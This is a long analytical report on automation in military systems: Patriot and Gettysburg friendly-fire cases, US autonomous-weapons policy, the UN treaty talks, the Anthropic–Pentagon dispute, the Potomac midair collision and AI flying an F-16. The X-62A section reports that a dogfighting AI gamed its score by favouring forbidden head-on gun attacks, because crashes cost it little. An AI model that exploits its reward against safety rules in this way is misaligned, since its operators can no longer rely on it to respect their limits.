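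Most of his evidence comes from the history of one weapon, and he admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors people will make than how many they will make or when. *Machine Failing* also doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer. It blames a development process in which operators tried the system only when it was too late to change the design. The F/A-18 case supports both views, since a better-trained officer might have remembered the mode and a better-designed console could have warned him that his order would launch a missile.

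### What the armed forces changed

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the war. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, when Hawley wrote *Patriot Wars*.

The Army also accepted that the system can be wrong. It added checks before firing, included cases like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators how to question the system's labels. But the training did not become much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before mastering this one. Similar mistakes recurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

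The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit to warn of every type of IFF failure.

### The same trust aboard USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose crew ejected safely. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. According to Shukla's timeline, the ship fired about a minute after detecting the jets.

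The ship's captain, not an automatic system, decided to fire. But Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Navy investigators found the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes their finding of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and the data link with other units were working. The ship's IFF had failed five times in the previous five hours. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew on duty did not know it was out of order.

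The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They also faulted how little time the ship had spent training with the carrier group. The Navy found related IFF software problems across its fleet and has spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

The Gettysburg and Patriot crews both treated a missing identification as a sign of danger, when the cause was failed equipment. A display showing whether the ship's own IFF was working might have made Gettysburg's crew more cautious. A similar display would not have helped the Patriot crew, because the fault was in the Tornado.

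### Would slower decisions let missiles through?

A Scud travels about 100 kilometres in a minute, so a call to headquarters can use up all the time available to stop it. Hawley accepts that high automation is necessary when many missiles arrive together, but warns that operators can also fail by trusting the software too little. US policy makes an exception for supervised defensive weapons largely because of such missile attacks. The Air Force's 2003 restrictions might have let a missile through, but no more came.

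By a rough calculation, firing is the better choice even when the crew has considerable doubt that the target is a missile. Suppose that a missile that gets through kills 28 people, as at Dhahran, a mistaken shot kills two, and interceptors always work. Firing then saves lives on average if the chance that the target is a missile is above 2 ÷ (2 + 28), or about 7%. Most missiles do less harm than the one at Dhahran, but even if they killed five people on average, the threshold would be only 29%.

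This calculation assumes that the crew would learn nothing new by waiting. In the Tornado's case, a short delay would probably have changed the label. The crew was also not facing a mass attack, since the Patriots engaged only nine missiles in 30 days. A sensible rule would allow automatic fire against a barrage of ballistic missiles but require a pause for a single object that could be an aircraft.

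That rule might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have reliably saved the F/A-18, because the computer had reported a ballistic missile, the threat that leaves the least time to pause. A second radar, far enough away to escape the interference, could have shown that there was no missile. It would have needed to share its data with the battery automatically, and the Defense Science Board found that this kind of connection was missing.

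## Rules for autonomous weapons

Armed forces largely write their own rules for weapons like Patriot. The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on designing, testing and approving weapons with autonomous functions. It bans no weapon, and the officials who give the required approvals all work for the Pentagon. Two outside attempts to set limits made little progress in 2026. A UN conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty, and the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models.

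### Which version applies

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". The revision added a flowchart of the approval decisions and a working group to help officials through them.

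President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate*, published the week of the deadline, still treated the update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force in early December. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which outsiders cannot check.

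Horowitz, who has since left government, told Breaking Defense that he sees "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum. Others worry about the speed of the rewrite. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defence secretary how he would protect troops and allies if the new text shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

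The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, and autonomous if it can select them itself, even when an operator can stop it. The classification does not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

The category matters because some weapons need approval from senior officials and others do not. These examples show how the rules would probably apply.

| Use | Category | Senior review |
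|---|---|---|
| An operator marks a tank and a drone flies into it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone attacks any tank it finds in a 5-kilometre square | Autonomous | Yes |
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | Supervised autonomous, defensive | No |
| The same gun selects people approaching the ship | Supervised autonomous | Yes |
| A drone finds and jams enemy radars by itself | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |

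To qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, an armed drone that loses its radio link must not select a target that no operator chose.

The defensive exemption covers supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and crewed vehicles from attacks too sudden or too large for people to handle one by one. It also covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify. The exemption applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. An aircraft is equipment even with a pilot inside, so this limit would not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

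DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities as outside the directive. Targeting software is harder to classify. A program that only proposes targets doesn't fire anything, and if an officer approves each target, the weapon that attacks it is semi-autonomous. But an officer who has to approve 500 targets in an eight-hour shift has 58 seconds for each, about as long as the Patriot crew had to recognise the Tornado.

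CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, should itself count as a weapon system. This seems right, because a mistake in the list of targets can kill people just as a mistake in a missile's seeker can. Counting it this way would also bring much ordinary military software under review, so the Pentagon would have to decide where a kill chain begins.

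### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American officials have said at the UN that the level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control of the weapon.

Suppose a commander knows that enemy tanks are hiding in a 5-kilometre square and that civilians have left it. The commander sends in a drone for two hours, set to attack any tank. This could satisfy the directive even though nobody approves the individual strikes, because a person has decided where, when and against what to use force.

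Artillery crews also rarely see what they hit, but a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, whereas the drone's software selects which object in the square to treat as a tank. The commander's judgement is therefore limited by how well they know when the software makes mistakes.

The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American phrase alongside those of allies, including NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and Britain's "meaningful human control". Britain's phrase sounds stricter, but British doctrine achieves that control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which could permit much the same weapons.

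### Testing, senior review and waivers

Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Civilian regulators rarely have to require this, because pedestrians do not usually try to fool a robotaxi. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, which must show the state of the system and provide clear steps for switching functions on and off.

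The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Developers must "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", and officials decide case by case whether they have done enough. One reason is that an error rate that is acceptable against a barrage of missiles may be far too high on patrol. But without a number, it is difficult to show that a weapon has failed its review.

Senior officials review weapons that are not exempt twice. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They look at whether the design allows for human judgement, how the developers plan to test it and what lawyers think of it. In the second review, before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the officials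 consider test results instead of plans.

It is unclear how much effect this review has. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon said it had not yet had to review any weapon under this process, according to Breaking Defense. Either nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon, or the exemptions covered every one proposed.

The deputy defence secretary can waive senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". Some such exception is probably unavoidable in a war, but a war is also when an enemy is most likely to find conditions that testers missed.

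Congress has some oversight through a law passed in 2024, which requires the Pentagon to report each year to the congressional defence committees on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would go further by writing review and verification into statute. This would matter because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without Congress, but not a statute. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* shows that legislating has some support in the Senate.

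### What the directive does not require

The directive does not require a person to decide on each strike, and Horowitz said in 2023 that it does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

A weapon also does not need approval from anyone outside the department. The nearest thing to an independent examiner is the Pentagon's own test office, which reports on whether new weapons work. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route, or about 14%. Most of these programmes are probably not autonomous weapons, but a new autonomous weapon could easily take this route.

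The directive also does not require public reports when a weapon attacks the wrong target. A robotaxi company must report a serious crash to NHTSA within five days, but the public learns about a military accident if the armed forces publish an investigation or somebody leaks it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons and to the problem of who is accountable for them.

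### Legal review under the laws of war

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review each new weapon and determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The US has not joined the 1977 treaty, but the Pentagon has required similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974.

Military lawyers ask whether a weapon causes needless suffering, whether troops can direct it at a military target, and whether a treaty bans it, as one bans lasers designed to blind. For a rifle, the answers are more or less the same everywhere, but whether troops can direct an autonomous weapon at a military target depends on where they use it.

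A hypothetical drone recognises 95% of tanks, mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks and attacks everything it labels a tank. In a desert with 20 tanks and 10 trucks, it would attack an average of 19 tanks and 0.1 trucks. On a motorway with 2 tanks and 1,000 trucks, it would attack an average of 1.9 tanks and 10 trucks. About 0.5% of its targets would be civilian in the desert and 84% on the motorway. Although the software is the same in both places, using it on the motorway would almost certainly be an indiscriminate attack.

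So a useful review has to state the conditions in which the weapon is lawful, much as an operational design domain sets out the conditions in which a driverless car is designed to operate. The review also depends on test data. If the 1% figure comes from trucks photographed in summer, lawyers know little about how the software performs on snow-covered trucks, and retraining the software could also change the figure.

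Passing the review does not make every use of the weapon lawful. Commanders must still distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. American officials stress that these duties fall on people, not machines. But a commander who relied in good faith on a wrong error rate may have committed no crime, and it would be very hard to prove that a programmer had been reckless years earlier, a problem critics call an accountability gap.

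The review's biggest weakness is that each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret. No outside body approves the result, and relatively few states are known to carry out these reviews systematically.

### The positions in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one.

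The largest camp wants a binding agreement, typically one that bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led it in 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed to target people. It would limit the kinds of target other autonomous weapons can attack and where and for how long they can operate, and would require a person who can intervene.

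Many in this camp want the limits to secure "meaningful human control." The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) repeated the demand during the November conference. In the example of the drone and the tanks, the test under the American standard is whether the commander made a sound decision before launch. Many supporters of meaningful control would also ask whether someone could follow the attack and stop it if a school bus drove into the square.

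Russia holds that existing law is enough. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. The US prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. In 2022, China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined very narrowly. Among other criteria, such a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to change its own behaviour in ways that people did not expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so they would give up little by accepting the ban.

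The disagreement is partly over whether the existing rules still work when software selects the target. The rules depend on a person weighing each attack, and supporters of a treaty argue that with an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody doing this when it matters. Russia can correctly answer that a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do is already breaking the law, but states disagree about how much a commander has to know, and the rules do not settle this.

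Any treaty would be hard to verify, because inspecting the hardware of a drone such as the Altius would not show whether a state was complying. Limits on targets would be somewhat easier to check after an attack, because an attack on people leaves evidence.

### The November 2026 conference

Support for international rules looked broad beforehand. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Voting for a resolution commits a state to very little, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

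The seven leading countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The last session ran through the night and ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites the Guardian.

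States agreed instead that an expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only at the end whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

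The Swiss view is too generous. The expert group had already spent years on a draft text, and 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. The new mandate gives the group more time, but Russia or the US can still block a binding protocol in 2028, as they could in 2026.

Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, as other states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The US, Russia and China joined neither ban, and several of Russia's neighbours have withdrawn from the mine treaty because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, though it could still discourage companies and smaller armed forces from developing the worst kinds.

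### What the US and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

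Even in writing, the promise would have been loose, because "involved" can describe a person who approves each strike or one who activates a drone two hours earlier. Directive 3000.09 would probably satisfy it without any changes. Presidents Biden and Xi made a more specific promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House recorded this in writing, though that promise could not be verified either.

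### Anthropic and the limits a supplier may set

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon sought contract changes that would remove such safeguards, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who could endanger military systems.

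The government argues that elected leaders and the commanders under them should decide how to use weapons within the law. A company that makes shells, for example, does not choose their targets. Software adds a practical worry because its maker may be able to change or withdraw it after delivery, perhaps during an operation.

On the other side, a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and companies in other industries often restrict how buyers use their products. "Any lawful use" is also a weak limit, because no US statute bans autonomous weapons and the main restraint is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or partly waive.

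In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

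The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Neither gives a supplier the right to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms. A company may refuse a contract, and the dispute is over how far the government may punish it for refusing. The designation's effect goes well beyond the loss of one customer, because it can also discourage other military contractors from using the company's products.

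The June memorandum tightened the government's position by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces rely on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company therefore could not withdraw a model even over safety concerns. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

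Requiring approval for changes to a weapon is sensible, because an unannounced update would make its earlier test results less reliable. The government could address the worry about sabotage by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. That would not settle the dispute, because the Pentagon objects to contractual limits as well as to a remote off switch.

### Speed, secrecy and outside checks

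Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed in January, saying the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He has since announced a command for autonomous warfare, and a memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) shows that officials are hurrying to set it up. There are good military reasons for some of this haste. Jamming can cut the link to a remotely piloted drone, but a drone that can finish its attack alone is still useful. An enemy may also change tactics every few weeks, too fast for a force that waits months for each software approval.

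A similar argument supports keeping test results secret. If the Pentagon published the finding that a drone fails to recognise tanks under a certain kind of netting, an enemy would use that netting to hide its tanks. Publishing the number of false alarms in a trial could also help an opponent.

The critics' strongest evidence comes from the Pentagon's own projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets, and published the results on 14 October 2026. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches these principles had filled three of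 its ten posts, and the Pentagon thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

Six officials also said their teams had identified risks in operational use, but finding risks is part of their job. The sample of ten is small compared with the more than 300 AI projects under way, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles are non-binding guidance. Still, a team that does not know who will monitor its system has no plan for noticing when the system starts to fail. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and oversight but had not carried them out by 22 October.

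Outside checks need not reveal secrets to the enemy. GAO's staff can see classified material, and in 1992 the office published the cause of Patriot's clock error while the system was still in service. Britain's published summary of the Tornado inquiry covered the software's part in the mistake. Both accounts came after people had died, but a small group of cleared reviewers from outside the department could examine a weapon's test results before it enters service, without publishing them. This would take perhaps a few weeks for each weapon, and the directive already has a waiver for emergencies that can't wait that long.

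## Military aircraft in civilian airspace

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. AI played no part, but the two aircraft were flying under different rules. The jet had to broadcast its position to nearby aircraft, while the helicopter was exempt. Armed forces also approve their own aircraft as safe to fly, including the combat aircraft that AI now flies in tests.

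### A gap of 75 feet

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by NTSB chair Homendy (2026), gives the fullest account. The helicopter's pilot was taking an annual flying test with night vision goggles. The helicopter was heading south on Route 4, a helicopter route along the river's east bank with a maximum height of 200 feet. The jet was approaching the airport's main runway from the south when the controller asked its crew to use runway 33 instead. This change took the jet around to the east and then across Route 4. Only 5% to 7% of northbound arrivals had used runway 33 in the previous year, and some Army pilots had never met one there.

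A helicopter flying at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33, and closer if the helicopter drifted towards the middle of the river. The altimeter of the helicopter in the collision probably read about 100 feet too low. The aircraft collided at 278 feet, so the crew may have seen a reading of about 180 feet and believed they were within the 200-foot limit. Investigators analysed 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route and found that 260 exceeded the maximum height at some point.

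### The warnings each crew had

| Time before collision | Warning | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet | Poor reception cut out the word "circling", and the instructor probably looked at the wrong aircraft |
| 48 seconds | An app on the helicopter crew's tablets could have sounded an alert | The crew were probably not looking at the tablets, and could not have heard them over the noise |
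| About 26 seconds | An alarm sounded in the control tower | The controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet, but did not say where it was |
| 19 seconds | TCAS said "Traffic, traffic" in the jet | Pilots must not manoeuvre on this alone, and the jet was too low for TCAS to order a climb |
| 17 seconds | The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet | Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction |

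The jet's crew reacted about one second before impact. The controller had never told them about the helicopter. He was handling both airplanes and helicopters, 12 aircraft in all, although enough staff were on duty to divide the work.

The helicopter's instructor said twice that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant keeping clear of it by eye. The controller approved the request. Several airplanes were approaching from the south, and through night-vision goggles they would have looked like a cluster of lights. The instructor answered so quickly that investigators think he replied out of habit. Helicopter crews around Washington knew that asking for visual separation was the fastest way through the airspace.

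The tower's alarm had also become much less effective as a warning. It could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour, and in research that the NTSB cites, 81% to 87% of alerts were needless. People learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, which is the reverse of automation bias. The alarm sounded the same whether two aircraft were about to collide or were already moving apart.

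### The broadcast that was never sent

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) lets aircraft report their own positions. An aircraft with ADS-B Out finds its position by satellite navigation and transmits it about once a second. ADS-B In lets an aircraft receive other aircraft's broadcasts and show them to its pilots. Since 2020, US rules have required ADS-B Out, but not ADS-B In, around the busiest airports and above 10,000 feet.

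Military aircraft may leave ADS-B Out off during "sensitive government missions". The Pentagon put this flight in that category because of its route and landing sites, even though it was a training flight.

The crew probably tried to broadcast anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to a mode that should have started ADS-B Out, although Army procedures prohibited this in flight. It did not broadcast because its settings were wrong. Investigators found no ADS-B data from the helicopter after the transponder was installed in April 2023, 21 months before the collision. A check at installation should have revealed the fault, and the Army had no routine check afterwards. The exemption made such a fault easy to miss because nobody would be surprised if a military helicopter did not broadcast.

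The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the crash, which suggests the exemption was not to blame. Radar was tracking the helicopter, so the controller's alarm would have sounded at about the same time with or without the broadcast, and the jet had no ADS-B In equipment to receive it.

A receiver in the jet could have made a large difference. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) puts the first alert from such a system at 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the TCAS warning. In the simulation, a voice also gave the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance. According to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), Homendy has said the collision would have been avoided if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In. That is likely but not certain, because city lights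 hid the helicopter until about ten seconds before impact, and the jet's crew might have had to break off the landing without ever seeing it.

### Years of close calls

The danger was on record long before. From October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Committee Leaders Call for Audits on DCA Airspace Safety Issues*. Many of these encounters were legal, because pilots keeping clear by eye have no minimum distance to observe, and some were harmless. More worrying, helicopters on Route 4 and the route it joins came within 500 feet of an airplane 348 times between 2018 and early 2025.

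In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet almost collided near the site of the later accident. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. Their managers did not act. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots", but the agency refused because it used that word only for places on the ground.

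FAA software automatically flagged risky encounters. It generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as a near mid-air collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Since the rules allowed helicopters to fly very close to airliners, a dangerous encounter could pass that check.

The Army knew even less, because it did not monitor flight data from its helicopters and the brigade's pilots had not filed a single hazard report in the year before the accident. TCAS issued about 15 orders a month to aircraft within ten nautical miles of the airport, but nobody routinely told a helicopter's operator that its aircraft had triggered one. One operator that did find out changed its procedures. The military could have changed how its crews flew, but it mostly did not see the data, which the civilian side had and did not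 act on.

The NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 in March 2025. But on 1 May, less than a week after the Army brigade involved in the collision resumed flights in the area, one of its helicopters broke off a landing at the Pentagon, and controllers had to order two airliners to abort their landings.

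### What Congress would change

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (IANS, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure in the House. The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that negotiators settled the civilian terms by mid-November. They did not agree on the military terms until 7 December.

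The compromise would require nearly all aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out, including military ones, to have ADS-B In by the end of 2031. Larger aircraft would need a built-in cockpit system, and some operators could take two more years to install it. Smaller aircraft could use portable receivers in some cases, according to Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*. As the case of the helicopter's tablets shows, a portable receiver helps only if the crew can hear it.

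The bill would also narrow the military exemption. Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The FAA would review the remaining exceptions every year, and the Government Accountability Office would compare how often agencies used them before and after the change. A new FAA office would coordinate with the Pentagon.

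The Army helicopter's flight would almost certainly have lost its exemption under this wording. The helicopter still would not have broadcast anything, because its transponder was set up incorrectly. The NTSB also recommended, less prominently, that the Army inspect its transponders at least once a year, and this may matter as much as the new legal limits.

Congress had not passed the compromise by 8 December, but its sponsors expected to attach it to a year-end spending package. Daleo counts 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations as still open.

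Legislation was needed partly because the FAA had declined to act. In November 2024, two months before the collision, it told the NTSB that it would not pursue further ADS-B requirements. Rulemaking is also slow even when the regulator is willing. The U.S. House of Representatives' February draft of the *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would have allowed 45 days to form a committee on fitting airliners with ACAS Xa, a year for its report, 18 months for a proposed rule and another year for the final one. The total is more than three and a half years before any deadline for installing the equipment.

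### How armed forces approve their own aircraft

The FAA approves the design of a civil aircraft, the factory that makes it and each aircraft that leaves the factory. US military aircraft need none of these approvals. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind most international aviation rules, also excludes military aircraft, but it requires governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft.

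Each US service has its own airworthiness authority instead. Its engineers compare a design with military criteria for areas such as structure, engines and software. If the aircraft falls short, they estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, and an official can formally accept the risk. Greater risks require a more senior official. This flexibility makes sense for a fighter, which may need to fly with a known weakness rather than leave troops without cover. But passengers in a nearby airliner share some of that risk, and nobody represents them when the official accepts it.

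The helicopter met Army standards. Each source of error in its altimeter was within tolerance, and a 100-foot error matters little at most heights. But Army procedures required crews to stay at least 100 feet above the ground on a route with a 200-foot ceiling, and that ceiling was 75 feet below the path of landing jets. The manufacturer's tests had shown that external fuel tanks increased the error, but the operator's manual had no correction for them. An airworthiness review of the helicopter alone could not have revealed the danger, which came from using an ordinary altimeter on that route.

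Britain has made its system more independent. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because those responsible assumed that a type with decades of service must be safe. The Military Aviation Authority, set up the following year, is part of the defence ministry but separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. The US services have no common regulator of this kind.

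This division of authority lets armed forces fly aircraft with machine-learning software much sooner than airlines can. The Air Force can approve a neural network for a test flight by limiting where the aircraft flies and putting a pilot aboard, without waiting for civil regulators to decide how to certify one.

### An F-16 flown by AI

The best-known example is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses as a flying simulator. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test AI in close-range dogfights.

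The project began with simulated combat. In August 2020 a program trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which pilots' training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. A simulated crash only lowered the program's score, so its developers had to make it follow human pilots' safety rules before it could fly a real aircraft.

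AI first flew the X-62A in December 2022, for more than 17 hours against simulated opponents. The Air Force reported some differences from the simulator but no major problems. By September 2023 the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the AI fought a real F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then attacking, then meeting the other aircraft nose to nose. According to DARPA, the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph; if that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

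Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch off the AI. They could not have relied on their reactions at such close range, so the AI also had to keep a minimum distance from the other aircraft and stay above a minimum height. The X-62A was built to test untried software, and it has a runtime monitor that checks the F-16's structural and aerodynamic limits. If the aircraft exceeds preset limits, the monitor can disconnect the software and return control to the pilots.

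DARPA said that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won. Moving the software from simulated combat to a real opponent in about three years is impressive engineering, but the flights are weak evidence of safety. Even if all 21 flights had gone without an intervention, we could say with 95% confidence only that pilots would need to intervene in fewer than about one flight in seven. The team also kept changing the software between flights, so they did not all test the same version.

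The flights were no danger to airliners because they were over the ranges around Edwards Air Force Base in California. Civil aircraft may not enter restricted airspace without permission while the military is using it. This is the simplest form of separation, and it does not depend on how the AI behaves as long as someone can keep the aircraft inside the boundary.

### When there is no pilot aboard

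The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in California in August and October 2025. Directive 3000.09 covers how such aircraft may select and attack targets, but not how they should behave near an airliner.

An uncrewed military aircraft normally needs FAA authorisation to leave restricted airspace, because it has no pilot aboard to look out for other traffic. The FAA can require a crewed aircraft to follow it or ground radar to monitor for conflicts. Large surveillance drones such as the Global Hawk can avoid most of the problem by climbing inside restricted airspace until they are above the airliners. An uncrewed combat jet that has to move between ordinary bases may not be able to do this.

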